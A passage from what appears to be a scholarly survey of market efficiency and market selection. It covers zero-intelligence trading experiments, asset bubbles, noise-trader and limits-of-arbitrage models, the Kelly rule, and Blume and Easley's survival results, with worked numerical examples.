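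There was also an older theorem to this effect, which Gjerstad and Shachat (2002), in *The Edgeworth exchange formulation of bargaining models and market experiments*, trace to work that Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter published in 1975. Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter proved that if people keep proposing random trades, but only ones that don't make themselves worse off, then under weak conditions they reach an allocation that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. Their process allows people to trade again after a mistake. In the example above, if the buyer at 6 got the cheapest unit, he could sell it to the buyer at 10 for 8, and both would gain. Gode and Sunder's markets forbade resale, so some mistakes became permanent.

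Sunder largely accepts the point about judgment. He now explicitly assumes that traders are free to refuse offers and have the judgment to avoid losses, but he calls this so weak a form of rationality that it is almost indistinguishable from the constraints that markets impose. He adds that he chose simple traders to make the analysis manageable, not to attack maximization. This leaves a narrower version of his main claim, that if traders can avoid losses, the rules of the market determine most of the rest of the outcome.

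Even the finding that traders need only avoid losses for the market to be efficient depends on a detail of the design. Gode and Sunder's programs discarded their old bids and asks after every trade and drew new ones, so a buyer who values the good at 10 and happens to bid 2 gets another chance. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes these extra chances and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough for an efficient outcome. In that setting, traders who learn do much better than random ones, whereas with fresh draws learning slightly lowers efficiency. Traders may therefore need little intelligence in the original design because they can try again so often.

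### Prices that do not settle

Efficiency concerns who ends up with the goods, which is separate from whether traders find the right price. The evidence that random traders also find the right price is much weaker.

Random traders' prices do narrow during a trading period. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade first and leave, and those who remain can only agree on prices near the competitive one. But all the traders return in the next period, and prices scatter again. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. They ask whether anyone would say the price of wheat had converged if the first buyer of the morning paid $624 for a contract, the next paid $371 and a later one paid $736, just because the last buyer of the day paid about the right amount.

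The average price can also be wrong. Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that it can differ a great deal from the competitive price when supply and demand are not symmetric, and that the size of the gap is predictable. For example, suppose every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer values the good at 150, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to 50. But random sellers never ask for less than 50 and usually ask for more, so the average price must be above 50. Cliff (2008) explains in *Market-Based Systems* that the possible prices in Gode and Sunder's markets happened to lie about evenly on either side of the competitive price, so the errors canceled out.

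Cliff and Bruten then gave the traders a simple way to learn. Each starts with a target profit margin. A seller raises it after seeing a trade at a price above his own, and lowers it when others are selling for less than he is asking. These traders' prices were significantly closer to the prices people produce than the random traders' prices were. This learning falls far short of working out the best strategy, but it was added to the traders and was not part of the auction's rules.

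Programs that use very different methods can also reach the competitive price when they trade together. Rust, Miller and Palmer, in *Behavior of Trading Automata in a Computerized Double Auction Market*, report on tournaments at the Santa Fe Institute that began in 1990. Prices typically converged and efficiency was close to 100 percent. Cliff says that more than 30 programs competed for $10,000 in prizes, and the best was a very simple one by the economist Todd Kaplan. It made no offers until the gap between bids and asks was small or time was running out, and then took the deal. It beat programs that tried to forecast prices or calculate the best bid.

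Kaplan's program succeeded because other traders moved their bids and offers closer together. Cliff notes that it does badly against copies of itself, since they all wait. So if competition spread the most profitable program through this market, the market could work worse.

### Assets that traders can resell

In all these markets, each buyer knows what a unit is worth to her and cannot resell it. Shares and houses are different, because much of their value to a buyer may come from reselling them later. A no-loss rule won't stop someone from paying 130 for a share worth 90 in dividends if he expects to sell it for 150.

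Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams studied this problem in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988). In their markets, people traded an asset that paid a random dividend at the end of every period, and everyone knew the odds. Valuing such an asset is simple. For example, if an asset pays either 0 or 20, with equal chances, in each of ten periods and is then worthless, its fundamental value is 100 at the start, 90 after the first dividend, and 10 just before the last.

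Prices often don't follow this path. Ladley writes that prices in such experiments typically rise above fundamental value early on, stay there, and crash toward the end. Smith and his colleagues found that experience with the same kind of market made bubbles less likely but did not eliminate them. They saw bubbles among business people as well as students. Researchers have since run similar markets with language models.

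The same auction rules that take random bidders to 99 percent efficiency can leave intelligent people far from the right price in an asset market. This is because asset traders need to predict one another, whereas traders in Gode and Sunder's markets need to know only their own values. Knowing an asset's dividends is not enough if traders suspect that others will overpay.

John Duffy and Utku Ünver tried to reproduce these bubbles with almost mindless traders. As Ladley explains, they replaced the private values with a cash account, and a trader could buy at any price that didn't overdraw it. Each price combined a random number with an anchor, and traders became less likely to be buyers as time passed. The cash limit is an ordinary budget constraint, the kind Gode and Sunder thought they had imposed, and it doesn't stop anyone from overpaying.

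Sunder has more favorable results from other double auctions for assets, in which traders had imperfect information about what the asset would pay. He and Karim Jamal found that prices reached the level predicted for perfectly rational forecasters even when the traders used rules of thumb that psychologists know to be biased. But he also reports that efficiency falls when traders hold inventories between linked markets. Market rules seem able to compensate for some errors in judging an asset, though not reliably for errors in judging what other people will pay for it.

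### Prices set by a minority

Prices can also be accurate because a few good judges set them. The best-known evidence comes from the Iowa political stock market, which researchers at the University of Iowa opened for the 1988 US presidential election. People used their own money to trade shares whose payout depended on how many votes each candidate received.

In *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (1992), Robert Forsythe and colleagues describe a market they ran in which traders tended to buy shares in the candidate they supported. Traders' loyalties also biased how they judged the candidates' debates. The prices still forecast the election result well, which the researchers credited to a minority of "marginal" traders who regularly made offers close to the market price and showed less of this bias.

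Suppose a share pays 1 for each percentage point of the vote that a candidate gets, and he will get 53. His supporters expect 58 and his opponents expect 48. If there are two supporters for each opponent and all stake the same amount, the average of their beliefs is about 54.7, which is too high. If a few traders who expect 53 join the market, they sell whenever the price is above 53 and buy whenever it is below. The price stays near 53 as long as they have the shares and cash to meet everyone else's orders.

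If good judges set the price, it can be accurate even when the errors of the two camps don't cancel out, unlike a price that is a weighted average of everyone's beliefs. But the good judges need enough money and have to keep trading. The Iowa evidence also does not prove that the traders who made offers near the market price set it, because people whose estimates are near the price will naturally make offers there.

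### Inferring what individuals are like

Becker pointed out that if rational and irrational households both buy less when prices rise, as he argued, then the many studies that confirm this are not evidence for either kind of household. Economists on both sides had missed this. The same problem arises in Sunder's classroom markets, where an observer who knew only that a market was 99 percent efficient could not tell whether the bids came from students or were generated at random.

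Other measurements can distinguish human traders from random ones. Prices vary about five times as much among random traders. Ladley also reports that in Gode and Sunder's human markets, individual profits drifted somewhat closer to their theoretical values from one day to the next, while random traders' profits did not. Researchers have to look at each person's bids and profits to find out whether people are learning.

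Market selection depends on how wealth moves between traders, and wealth can move while efficiency stays the same. Suppose a buyer values a good at 10 and bids at random between 0 and 10, and a seller has a cost of 3. If the seller has no rivals and waits for a bid of at least 9, he will need about ten bids on average, and he will take at least 6 of the 7 that the trade is worth. The trade is as efficient as it would be at a price of 5. The buyer never makes a loss, but over many such trades she ends up much poorer than someone who bid more carefully.

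We also can't safely infer from a bad price that the traders are incoherent. Someone who buys into a bubble because he expects to sell at a higher price may be maximizing expected utility, and his expectation will have been correct if he sells in time.

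## The view that irrational traders survive because betting against them is risky

Milton Friedman argued that speculators who make prices less stable lose money. A speculator profits by buying at low prices and selling at high ones, which raises the low prices and lowers the high ones. To do the opposite, he would have to buy high and sell low. Traders who push prices away from fundamental value should therefore go broke.

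Around 1990 several economists replied that betting against irrational traders is risky. Informed traders who dislike the risk may bet too little to correct prices, and they may earn less than the irrational traders.

### Do destabilizing speculators lose money?

Friedman was writing about currencies. *The Antagonists* (Tavlas, 2024) recounts his disagreement with the economist Ragnar Nurkse, who had argued that floating exchange rates lead to destabilizing speculation, mainly on the evidence of the French franc from 1922 to 1926. Friedman answered that the franc's speculators had correctly anticipated changes in the economy. *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices* (Fama, 1965) made a similar case for shares. Fama argued that when a share's price starts to rise above its value, sophisticated traders sell it and stop the bubble from developing, provided there are enough of these traders and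 they have sufficient resources.

Friedman's claim does not hold in general, even when everyone is rational. *Price Destabilizing Speculation* (Hart and Kreps, 1986) describes a crop that normally sells for $10 but sells for $1,000 in the one period in a hundred when demand surges. A warning comes before every surge, but nine warnings in ten are false. After a warning, speculators buy 50 units at $10 and store them, losing 40 percent to spoilage. If the surge comes, they sell the remaining 30 units for $30,000. If it doesn't, and there is no new warning, they sell the 30 units anyway and the price falls to $9. The speculators make a large profit on average, but these sales lower a price that would otherwise have stayed at $10.

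Hart and Kreps admit that they chose the details to get this result, including that the stored units do nothing to lower the $1,000 price. Ljungqvist (1993), in *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, finds that Friedman's claim holds in an example where monetary shocks are short-lived and fails in one where they persist. Jeremy Stein shows that new speculators can make a price less informative for those already trading, again with only rational traders. None of this helps irrational traders survive, because to survive they must avoid losing money to the people who bet against them.

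### A market where opinion is the only risk

De Long and colleagues built a model in which irrational traders might survive. It has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend, *r*, every period forever. One is a safe asset that anyone can convert to or from money at a rate of one to one, so its price is always 1. The other exists in a fixed quantity, so its price can move, but its fundamental value is also 1 because its dividends are identical and certain.

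Traders live for two periods. They buy assets when young, then sell them to the next generation when old and spend the money. A fraction μ of them are noise traders, who misjudge the next period's price by a random amount ρ, with mean ρ\* and variance σ². If ρ is 0.02, the noise traders of that generation expect to sell for 0.02 more than they should. The other traders, called sophisticated, know the true odds. Everyone maximizes expected wealth minus γ times the variance of wealth, where γ measures dislike of risk.

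Let G be the true expected gain from holding a unit of the second asset instead of putting the same money in the safe one, and let V be the variance of its price next period. A sophisticated trader then buys G/(2γV) units and a noise trader buys (G + ρ)/(2γV). If there is one unit per trader, average holdings must equal 1, so G + μρ = 2γV. De Long and colleagues assume that the same pattern repeats forever and solve for the price:

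p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ\*)/(1 + r) + μρ\*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

The 1 is the fundamental value. The term μ(ρ − ρ\*)/(1 + r) raises the price when the current noise traders are more optimistic than usual and lowers it when they are less optimistic. The term μρ\*/r is the lasting effect of noise traders' average optimism. The final term is a discount for the risk that today's buyers will have to sell to a next generation whose noise traders are less optimistic.

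For example, let r be 0.05, let half the traders be noise traders, let ρ\* and σ both be 0.02, and let γ be 138. Average optimism adds 0.20 to the price and the risk discount subtracts 0.50, so the average price is 0.70. The sophisticated traders know that the asset pays exactly as much as one that costs 1, but they hold only 0.6 units each on average, while noise traders hold 1.4. The sophisticated traders don't buy more at the low price because they can't count on selling at a higher one.

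### Higher returns and lower utility

The average return of noise traders minus that of sophisticated traders is

ρ\* − (1 + r)²(ρ\*² + σ²)/(2γμσ²)

Noise traders can earn more than rational traders only if they are optimistic on average, because only then do they hold more of the underpriced asset. But if they are too optimistic, they bid its price up until it is no longer underpriced.

Noise traders still lose money by buying high and selling low, as Friedman argued, but in the example their larger holdings more than make up for it. They hold 0.8 more units than sophisticated traders, and each unit earns 0.015 more per period than the same money in the safe asset, which gives them an advantage of 0.012. Buying most when other noise traders are also buying and the price is high costs them 0.008, so they earn 0.004 more than sophisticated traders overall. If the other numbers stay the same,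 noise traders earn more whenever ρ\* is between about 0.01 and 0.04.

Higher returns do not make the noise traders better off. The sophisticated traders have chosen the best available combination of return and risk, so anyone who earns more on average must be taking more risk than the extra return is worth. Each noise trader in the example would need an extra 0.016 or so per period, four times their lead in returns, to be as well off as a sophisticated trader.

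So whether noise traders spread depends on what newcomers copy. De Long and colleagues first suppose that some newcomers switch to whichever strategy recently earned more money. With the numbers above, noise traders then tend to increase if they make up more than 40 percent of the market and to die out if they make up less. If newcomers instead copy the strategy that gave its users more utility, noise traders dwindle from any starting point. De Long and colleagues prefer the rule based on money because they doubt that people choosing a new manager for a pension fund, for example, correct properly for risk. Their assumption seems realistic, but copying is a different process from accumulating wealth, and a few lucky traders can produce a high average return while most of the others end up poor.

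The value of 138 for γ also needs a defense. It means that a trader would give up 0.0125 to escape a price risk with a standard deviation of only 0.0095. A lower value would not avoid the problem, because the equations imply that, when dividends are certain, noise traders can earn more than sophisticated traders only if people would pay more than a full standard deviation to escape the price risk of an average holding. Few investors are that risk-averse. Mispricing can last even when the traders who cause it lose money. With a γ of 4, the average price in the example would be about 1.19, still well away from fundamental value, but the noise traders would lose heavily to the sophisticated traders.

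De Long and colleagues also consider uncertain dividends. If the dividend has a standard deviation of 0.05, a γ of about 4 is enough for the noise traders in the example to earn more. But most of the risk is then ordinary business risk, and we should expect people who bear more of it to earn more. The paper's most surprising claim, that noise traders can profit from a risk that they alone create, is therefore better read as a possibility than as a description of real markets.

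Their evidence that opinion moves prices is clearer than their evidence that noise traders profit. They cite Richard Roll's finding that news about the weather, which should be the main influence on orange juice prices, could not explain much of the movement in orange juice futures. They also note that American shares had returned about 8 percent a year after inflation over some 60 years, while safe bonds had returned about zero. Their model can produce such a gap, since fear of noise traders keeps share prices low. But economists have proposed other explanations for the gap, and we cannot tell from it which shareholders were the noise traders.

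### Spreading bets and waiting longer

A trader who faces many unrelated mispricings can reduce his risk by spreading his money among them. If he divides it equally among 100 independent, equally risky bets, the standard deviation of his total return is a tenth of what it would be on a single bet. De Long and colleagues accept this, so their model requires noise traders' errors to move the market as a whole. Otherwise, arbitrageurs would spread their bets and remove the mispricing. The model therefore applies better to general optimism about shares than to a mistake about one small company.

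A long horizon also makes it less risky to bet against noise traders. A trader who never has to close his positions can profit from arbitrage by selling the safe asset short at 1, buying the risky one at 0.70 and keeping the 0.30, whatever noise traders think next year. De Long and colleagues conclude that even one such trader could push the risky asset's price to its fundamental value.

Traders with long but limited horizons fall in between. They collect dividends while they wait, which in the example amount to about 7 percent a year on the purchase price, compared with 5 percent on the safe asset. They also have more chances to sell at a good price. So the longer their horizons, the more they buy and the closer the price gets to 1. But professional investors often have short horizons even if they expect long careers. De Long and colleagues mention that pension funds review their managers'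 performance every three years, so a manager whose bet takes five years to pay off may lose the account before it does.

### When clients withdraw their money

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) focuses on the client's role in the problem. It begins with two identical contracts for German government bonds, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts up 6,500 marks in deposits. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000, the exchange demands another 5,000 marks from him at once. The two prices must still be equal when the contracts expire, so he will make a profit if he can find the money, but otherwise he has to close the position at a loss.

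Most arbitrageurs invest other people's money, and their clients don't fully understand what they do. When an arbitrageur loses money, a client can't tell whether he was unlucky, whether the assets he traded became even more mispriced, or whether he is bad at his job. The client may rationally withdraw money, but if the loss came from worsening mispricing, the withdrawal comes just when the expected profit is highest. Shleifer and Vishny call this performance-based arbitrage.

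In their numerical example, multiplied here by 100, an asset is worth 100, and everyone will learn this in period 3. In period 1, noise traders are pessimistic and will invest only 70 in it. Arbitrageurs have 20. If they invest it all, the price is 70 + 20 = 90, and they own 22.2 percent of the asset.

In period 2, noise traders may recover their senses, in which case the price goes to 100. Or they may become gloomier and put in only 60. The price then depends on how much money the arbitrageurs still have. Shleifer and Vishny assume that for every 1 percent the arbitrageurs lose, the funds they manage shrink by 1.2 percent, because clients withdraw a little on top of the loss. This table compares their result with two milder cases:

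| What clients do after a loss | Arbitrageurs' funds | Price in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all the money lost | 20.0 | 80.0 |
| Neither add nor withdraw money | 17.1 | 77.1 |
| Withdraw money as well | 16.4 | 76.4 |

When investors withdraw their money, the arbitrageurs own only 21.4 percent of the asset in period 2. They have sold some of it even though buying at 76.4 will return 31 percent by period 3, compared with 11 percent for buying at 90 and holding until then. The selling also makes the market more fragile. Each additional unit of pessimism now lowers the price by about 1.36, because the resulting losses force arbitrageurs to sell more.

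A careful arbitrageur can prepare for this by keeping some cash. In the example, doing so pays if the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, arbitrageurs invest only 17.4 in period 1. Their fear of a later loss makes the initial mispricing larger, with a price of 87.4 instead of 90, but the price then falls only to 77.7 if pessimism deepens.

In this example, most of the fall from 80 to 76.4 comes from the arbitrageurs' own losses, and clients' withdrawals account for less than 1. The withdrawals would have a larger effect if clients were quicker to leave or if arbitrageurs had borrowed. Shleifer and Vishny think that lenders may be even more important than clients, because they usually demand repayment as soon as the value of the collateral falls close to the debt. They do not claim that performance-based arbitrage always makes markets worse. If prices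 recover gradually, early gains attract new money, which can speed up the rest of the recovery.

Critics could object that clients are slow to leave, that a fund with several strategies seldom loses on all of them at once, and that funds can forbid withdrawals. Shleifer and Vishny reply that some hedge funds lock up clients' money for one to three years, but that clients dislike this because it can leave them stuck with a bad manager. In 1993, closed-end funds, which don't have to return clients' money on demand, held about $20 billion of American shares, while ordinary mutual funds held $617 billion. An arbitrageur who fears withdrawals may also sell before clients ask for their money back.

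Investors who use their own money and can wait for prices to recover are a problem for this view. If enough of them buy when prices are furthest below value, the price recovers and other arbitrageurs no longer have to sell. Shleifer and Vishny concede this, but argue that after a large shock most of the people who understand a given market have already invested all they can. Outsiders with money lack that knowledge, and they can't easily raise more from clients because they have no record in that market. Their argument is more convincing for an obscure bond than for the shares of a famous company.

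They give the shares of American commercial banks in 1990 and 1991 as an example. As the shares fell, many funds that specialized in cheap shares bought them. Prices kept falling, clients left, and the funds had to sell. Bank shares later did very well, but many of the funds had not lasted long enough to benefit.

If this account is right, competition among arbitrageurs rewards having patient clients as well as good judgment. Shleifer and Vishny expect clients to be more patient with an old fund that has a long record than with a new one. If two such funds held the same beliefs and made the same trades, the older one could earn more in the long run because it would still have money when the mispricing was greatest. The new fund could fail even if it had valued the asset correctly.

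### The extra cost of betting on a fall

An arbitrageur who thinks an asset is underpriced can buy it and wait. If he thinks it is overpriced and doesn't own it, he has to borrow it and sell it short. He normally pays the lender a fee and puts up collateral, and the lender may ask for the asset back at a bad moment. An arbitrageur who shorts a share at 100 that is worth 60, and pays 10 a year to borrow it, makes no profit if the price takes four years to fall to 60.

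A short seller's losses also have no upper limit, and his position grows as the price rises. If he shorts a share at 100 and the price rises to 150, he has lost 50 and owes a share worth 150, so another 10 percent rise would cost him 15 instead of 10. Someone who buys a share at 100 and sees it fall to 50 would lose only 5 on another 10 percent fall.

These costs can let optimists set prices. Suppose a share is worth 100, but half the traders think it is worth 120 and the other half think it is worth 80. If both groups bet equally, their errors can cancel out. If the pessimists can't sell short, they can only avoid owning the share, and the optimists may bid it up to almost 120. Even a trader who knows the right value can't profit from the optimists' mistake if he can't sell short either.

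Shleifer and Vishny note that regulations and funds' own rules limit short selling at many institutions. They believe the risk of betting against irrational traders helps explain why "glamour" stocks, whose prices are high relative to earnings or assets, have had low returns despite being more volatile than average. Rational investors would demand higher returns for that volatility. The opposite bet, on cheap "value" stocks, had beaten the American market in only about 60 percent of one-year periods, though much more reliably over five years, so a manager whose clients judge him every year might sensibly avoid it.

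### Why informed traders may join a bubble

Informed traders may do better by joining noise traders than by betting cautiously against them. De Long and colleagues point out that a trader with a short horizon can study the signals noise traders follow and buy before them. In 1936, the British economist John Maynard Keynes described such investors as trying to "guess better than the crowd how the crowd will behave."

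Suppose a share is worth 100 but trades at 150, and its price is rising by 5 percent a month. An informed trader who holds it for another month gains 7.50 if the bubble continues and loses 50 if the price falls back to 100. He expects to profit if the chance of a crash that month is below about 13 percent, even though he knows the share is overpriced.

Fama's sophisticated traders would prevent a bubble by selling together, but in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier explain why they might not. In their model, no single trader has enough money to burst the bubble, and traders discover the overpricing at different times. A trader who has just discovered it doesn't know whether he is among the first or the last. If he is among the first, the price will keep rising for a while, and he misses those gains by selling now. So he waits, and so do the others, although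 they all know the bubble will eventually burst. The bubble lasts because they can't coordinate, and it can end suddenly when news leads many of them to sell at once.

There is some evidence that professionals behave this way. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel examined hedge funds' shareholdings around the technology bubble of the late 1990s. Hedge funds were well placed to bet against technology shares because they face fewer restrictions than most investors, but they were heavily invested in them instead. They also tended to reduce their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell. This timing suggests that many managers knew the shares were overpriced, though it is hard to prove from holdings alone what they believed when they bought.

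Bubble-riding is a more serious problem for Friedman's argument than cautious arbitrage, because a cautious arbitrageur still pushes the price in the right direction. A coherent and well-informed trader who rides a bubble makes the price less accurate, and competition makes him richer if he sells in time.

### Why some mispricing has to remain

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices could not be perfectly accurate even without bubbles or nervous clients. Finding out what a company is worth takes time and money. If the share price already reflected everything anyone could discover, nobody would profit from research, so nobody would do it. But without research, the price could not reflect that information.

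Suppose it costs 10,000 to study a company properly, and an analyst who does so can buy 5,000 shares before her trading moves the price. She needs to make at least 2 a share to cover her costs, so she won't bother if she expects the price to be within 2 of the right value. As analysts give up, the price becomes less accurate and research becomes profitable again. The market settles where the remaining errors are just large enough to cover the cost of finding them.

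This requires some trading that isn't based on information, as Black also thought. Otherwise, anyone could watch the price and work out what the analysts had learned, and the analysts would again earn nothing for their work. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random changes in the asset's supply prevent this, without any assumption that someone is irrational.

In their account, informed traders make more money from trading but are no better off than the uninformed once they have paid for their research. If they were, more people would become informed until the advantage was gone. Competition therefore gives no reason for uninformed traders to disappear, provided they understand how little they know and learn what they can from prices. This argument doesn't apply to the noise traders in De Long and colleagues' model, because they overrate what they know.

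## Which traders accumulate wealth

A few lucky traders can raise a group's average return, so the noise traders who earned higher average returns in the 1990 model would not necessarily end up with most of the market's wealth. To test the market selection hypothesis, economists had to follow traders' wealth over many periods. They found that which traders accumulate wealth depends on how much they save, their attitude to risk and what they can bet on, as well as how accurately they forecast.

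### Betting for growth

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a gambler can bet on it at even money as often as he likes. If he bets half his wealth on heads every time, his expected wealth rises by 10 percent a toss. But a win multiplies his wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The average natural logarithm of these factors is 0.6 × log 1.5 + 0.4 × log 0.5 = −0.034, so in the long run his wealth shrinks by about 3 percent a toss. Expected wealth rises only because, if many gamblers bet this way, a few would be lucky enough to win huge sums and pull up the average.

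If a trader can bet at even money on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, his wealth grows fastest, at about 2 percent a toss, when he bets 20 percent of it on heads each time. This is the Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956. In a market that sells tickets on both outcomes, a trader follows the rule by dividing his money in proportion to the true probabilities. Here he would put 60 percent on heads and 40 percent on tails, which at even money has the same payoff as betting 20 percent on heads.

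A trader whose utility is the logarithm of wealth follows the Kelly rule, but other coherent traders don't. Someone who values every dollar equally bets everything on each toss, and the first tails ruins him. A more cautious trader, whose utility is −1 divided by his wealth, bets only about 10 percent of his wealth, which grows by 1.5 percent a toss. An equally cautious trader who wrongly believes that the chance of heads is 65 percent bets about 15 percent, and his wealth grows by 1.9 percent a toss. His mistake partly offsets his caution, so he accumulates wealth faster than the trader who knows the odds.

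Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied such contests in 1992, in a market where prices depend on what traders bet. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, their 2008 survey of the subject, reports that a trader ends up with everything if his rule gives the highest expected growth in wealth share. If everyone saves at the same rate, the winning rule is to bet the true probabilities. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, conclude that markets in this model select for an attitude toward risk rather than for rationality. Rational traders with accurate beliefs can vanish if they have the wrong attitude toward risk, and irrational ones can survive if their mistakes bring them closer to the Kelly rule.

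### The survival index

In Alvaro Sandroni's 2000 model, traders choose how much to save as well as what to bet on, and their attitudes toward risk no longer affect who accumulates wealth. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended his result to any economy whose outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing. This includes economies with complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible event. The proof also requires that total output stay within fixed limits.

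In a complete market, a trader who thinks an event likely buys claims on it from those who think it unlikely, and patient traders buy claims on the future from impatient ones. A trader who forecasts worse or is less patient than her rival therefore sells more and more of the claims that turn out to pay. An extra unit of consumption becomes worth ever more to her relative to its value to him. He can't consume more than the economy's output, so an extra unit never becomes worthless to him. Its value to her must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if her consumption falls to zero. Her attitude toward risk affects how fast her consumption falls, but not whether it does.

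Blume and Easley sum up a trader's prospects in a survival index:

sᵢ = log βᵢ − Σ p(s) × log(p(s) / pᵢ(s))

Here βᵢ is trader *i*'s discount factor, the weight she gives to next period's utility compared with this period's. The sum runs over the possible states *s*, where p(s) is the true probability of a state and pᵢ(s) is the probability she assigns to it. This sum is the relative entropy of her beliefs, which is zero if they are exactly right and positive otherwise. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

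Suppose people bet every period on a fair coin. Trader A correctly believes the chance of heads is 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.96. Trader B believes the chance is 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.99. A's index is log 0.96 = −0.041. B's relative entropy is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) = 0.020, so her index is log 0.99 − 0.020 = −0.030. Because B's index is higher, her share of wealth converges to 1, and the price of a ticket that pays 1 on heads converges to 0.6.

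If both have logarithmic utility, A spends 4 percent of his wealth every period and B spends 1 percent. B loses about 2 percent a period relative to A through bad bets but gains about 3 percent by saving more, so A eventually disappears. This doesn't make A irrational, because he wanted to consume early and did. If the two were equally patient, B would disappear instead.

Patience can easily outweigh accuracy because relative entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the error. A trader who thinks the chance of heads is 0.55 has a relative entropy of only 0.005, and a discount factor of 0.965 instead of 0.96 more than offsets this. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan 2008) finds the same in a growing economy, where risk aversion also enters the index. Investors with wrong beliefs cannot survive if everyone has the same preferences, but if preferences differ even slightly,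 an investor whose beliefs stay far from the truth can come to dominate.

### What the price learns

When traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, the market price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose two traders have equal wealth and put the chance of heads at 0.5 and 0.6, so a ticket that pays 1 on heads costs 0.55. If the coin lands heads, the second trader's share of wealth rises from 50 to 54.5 percent. A statistician who had given the two hypotheses even odds would now also assign 54.5 percent to the second. Blume and Easley show that wealth shares match these probabilities exactly, so the market price changes as the forecast of someone who learns by Bayes' rule would.

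This learning only selects the most accurate of the beliefs that traders already hold. If the coin is fair and two traders put the probability of heads at 0.35 and 0.6, the price settles at 0.6. Errors that cancel out don't keep the price correct for long either. If the beliefs are 0.4 and 0.6 and the traders have equal wealth, the price starts at the correct 0.5. But neither trader has an advantage, so their relative wealth follows a random walk, and each will at times own nearly everything. The price therefore swings between about 0.4 and about 0.6 and is correct only briefly as it passes 0.5.

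Prices can be more accurate if traders give some weight to the market price, according to Dindo and Massari (2019) in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*. Suppose the traders who believe 0.35 and 0.6 each bet on the average of their own view and the market price. When the price is near 0.6, the first trader bets as if the chance were about 0.475. This is closer to the truth than 0.6, so he gains wealth and pulls the price down. When the price is near 0.35, the second trader also bets as if the chance were about 0.475, gains wealth, and pushes the price up. Both survive, although neither reasons fully rationally about what the price means, and their combined forecast can be more accurate than either trader's own view.

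### When traders cannot bet on their disagreement

Suppose two traders agree on the chance of sunshine but disagree about whether rain or snow is more likely on other days. If the only available ticket pays on sunny days, neither can profit from the other's mistake. Economists call such markets incomplete, and real markets are incomplete in many ways.

Blume and Easley construct an incomplete market in which the better forecaster's share of wealth shrinks toward zero. One trader knows that an asset will double his money each period, while another wrongly expects it to triple hers. Given their assumed preferences, the first trader saves 25 percent of his wealth each period, and the second saves 37.5 percent because she expects a better return. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of her wealth to his rises by half each period. If they start out equal, he has less than 3 percent of their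 joint wealth after nine periods.

He would like to bet that the asset won't triple investors' money, but no such bet is available. In a similar example with complete markets, the optimist would vanish. Blume and Easley admit that the details are contrived, but Coury and Sciubba show that the problem is more general. In a broad class of incomplete markets, a trader's survival never proves that her beliefs are accurate, because some inaccurate beliefs would have led her to make the same trades. They also find cases in which a trader with wrong beliefs survives and influences prices despite being less patient than a trader who knows the truth.

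### Can noise traders survive as a group?

In a second paper, *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), De Long and his coauthors argued that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market. These traders underestimate the risk of particular assets, so they hold more of them and earn higher average returns. Most of these traders fall behind, but in the model a lucky few grow rich so fast that the group's share of wealth rises.

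The coin example from earlier shows what is wrong with this argument. Imagine a million gamblers who each bet half their wealth on every toss of their own coin. Their average wealth rises at first by about 10 percent a toss. But after 1,000 tosses only about 2 percent are richer than when they began, and after 10,000 tosses probably none are. In an infinite population, someone would always be lucky enough to keep the average rising, but real markets have a finite number of traders. Blume and Easley show that if the population is fixed and each noise trader's share of wealth goes to zero, the group's share does too.

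They also object that De Long and his coauthors took prices as given. If overconfident traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and better-informed traders could profit by betting against them. Together, these objections seem decisive against the 1991 argument, but they don't rule out every way a mistaken trader might survive, since the cautious gambler who overestimated his odds did outgrow the one who knew them.

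### Influencing prices without surviving

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, show that traders who have lost their money can still affect prices, although defenders of market selection usually assume otherwise. In their model, two traders own a share that pays a single dividend at a distant date. One knows the dividend's expected growth rate, and the other is always too pessimistic about it. With logarithmic utility, the pessimist is certain to end up with a negligible share of wealth.

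In one numerical example, the pessimist underestimates growth by about 13 percentage points, and the dividend comes after 400 periods. By period 100, the rational trader almost certainly owns nearly all the wealth. Yet over a wide range of possible outcomes, the share's volatility is about 90 percent, compared with 18 percent if either trader were alone in the market. When the horizon is very long, the pessimist influences the price for about the first third of it.

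The pessimist has spent his money on claims that pay in a disaster. Disasters are rare, so he is usually poor. But his bids help set the price of those claims, which make up a large part of the share's value today because consumption would be so scarce in a disaster.

The example depends on traders consuming only at the end. Kogan and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, let them consume throughout and apply a stricter test of influence. They prove that inaccurate traders neither survive nor affect prices if either total output or relative risk aversion has an upper limit. Relative risk aversion measures how much people dislike gambling with a given percentage of their consumption. Outside these conditions, the hypothesis can fail. If people become ever more risk-averse as they grow richer, they may trade only a little consumption even when they disagree enormously, and the worse forecaster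 keeps a share.

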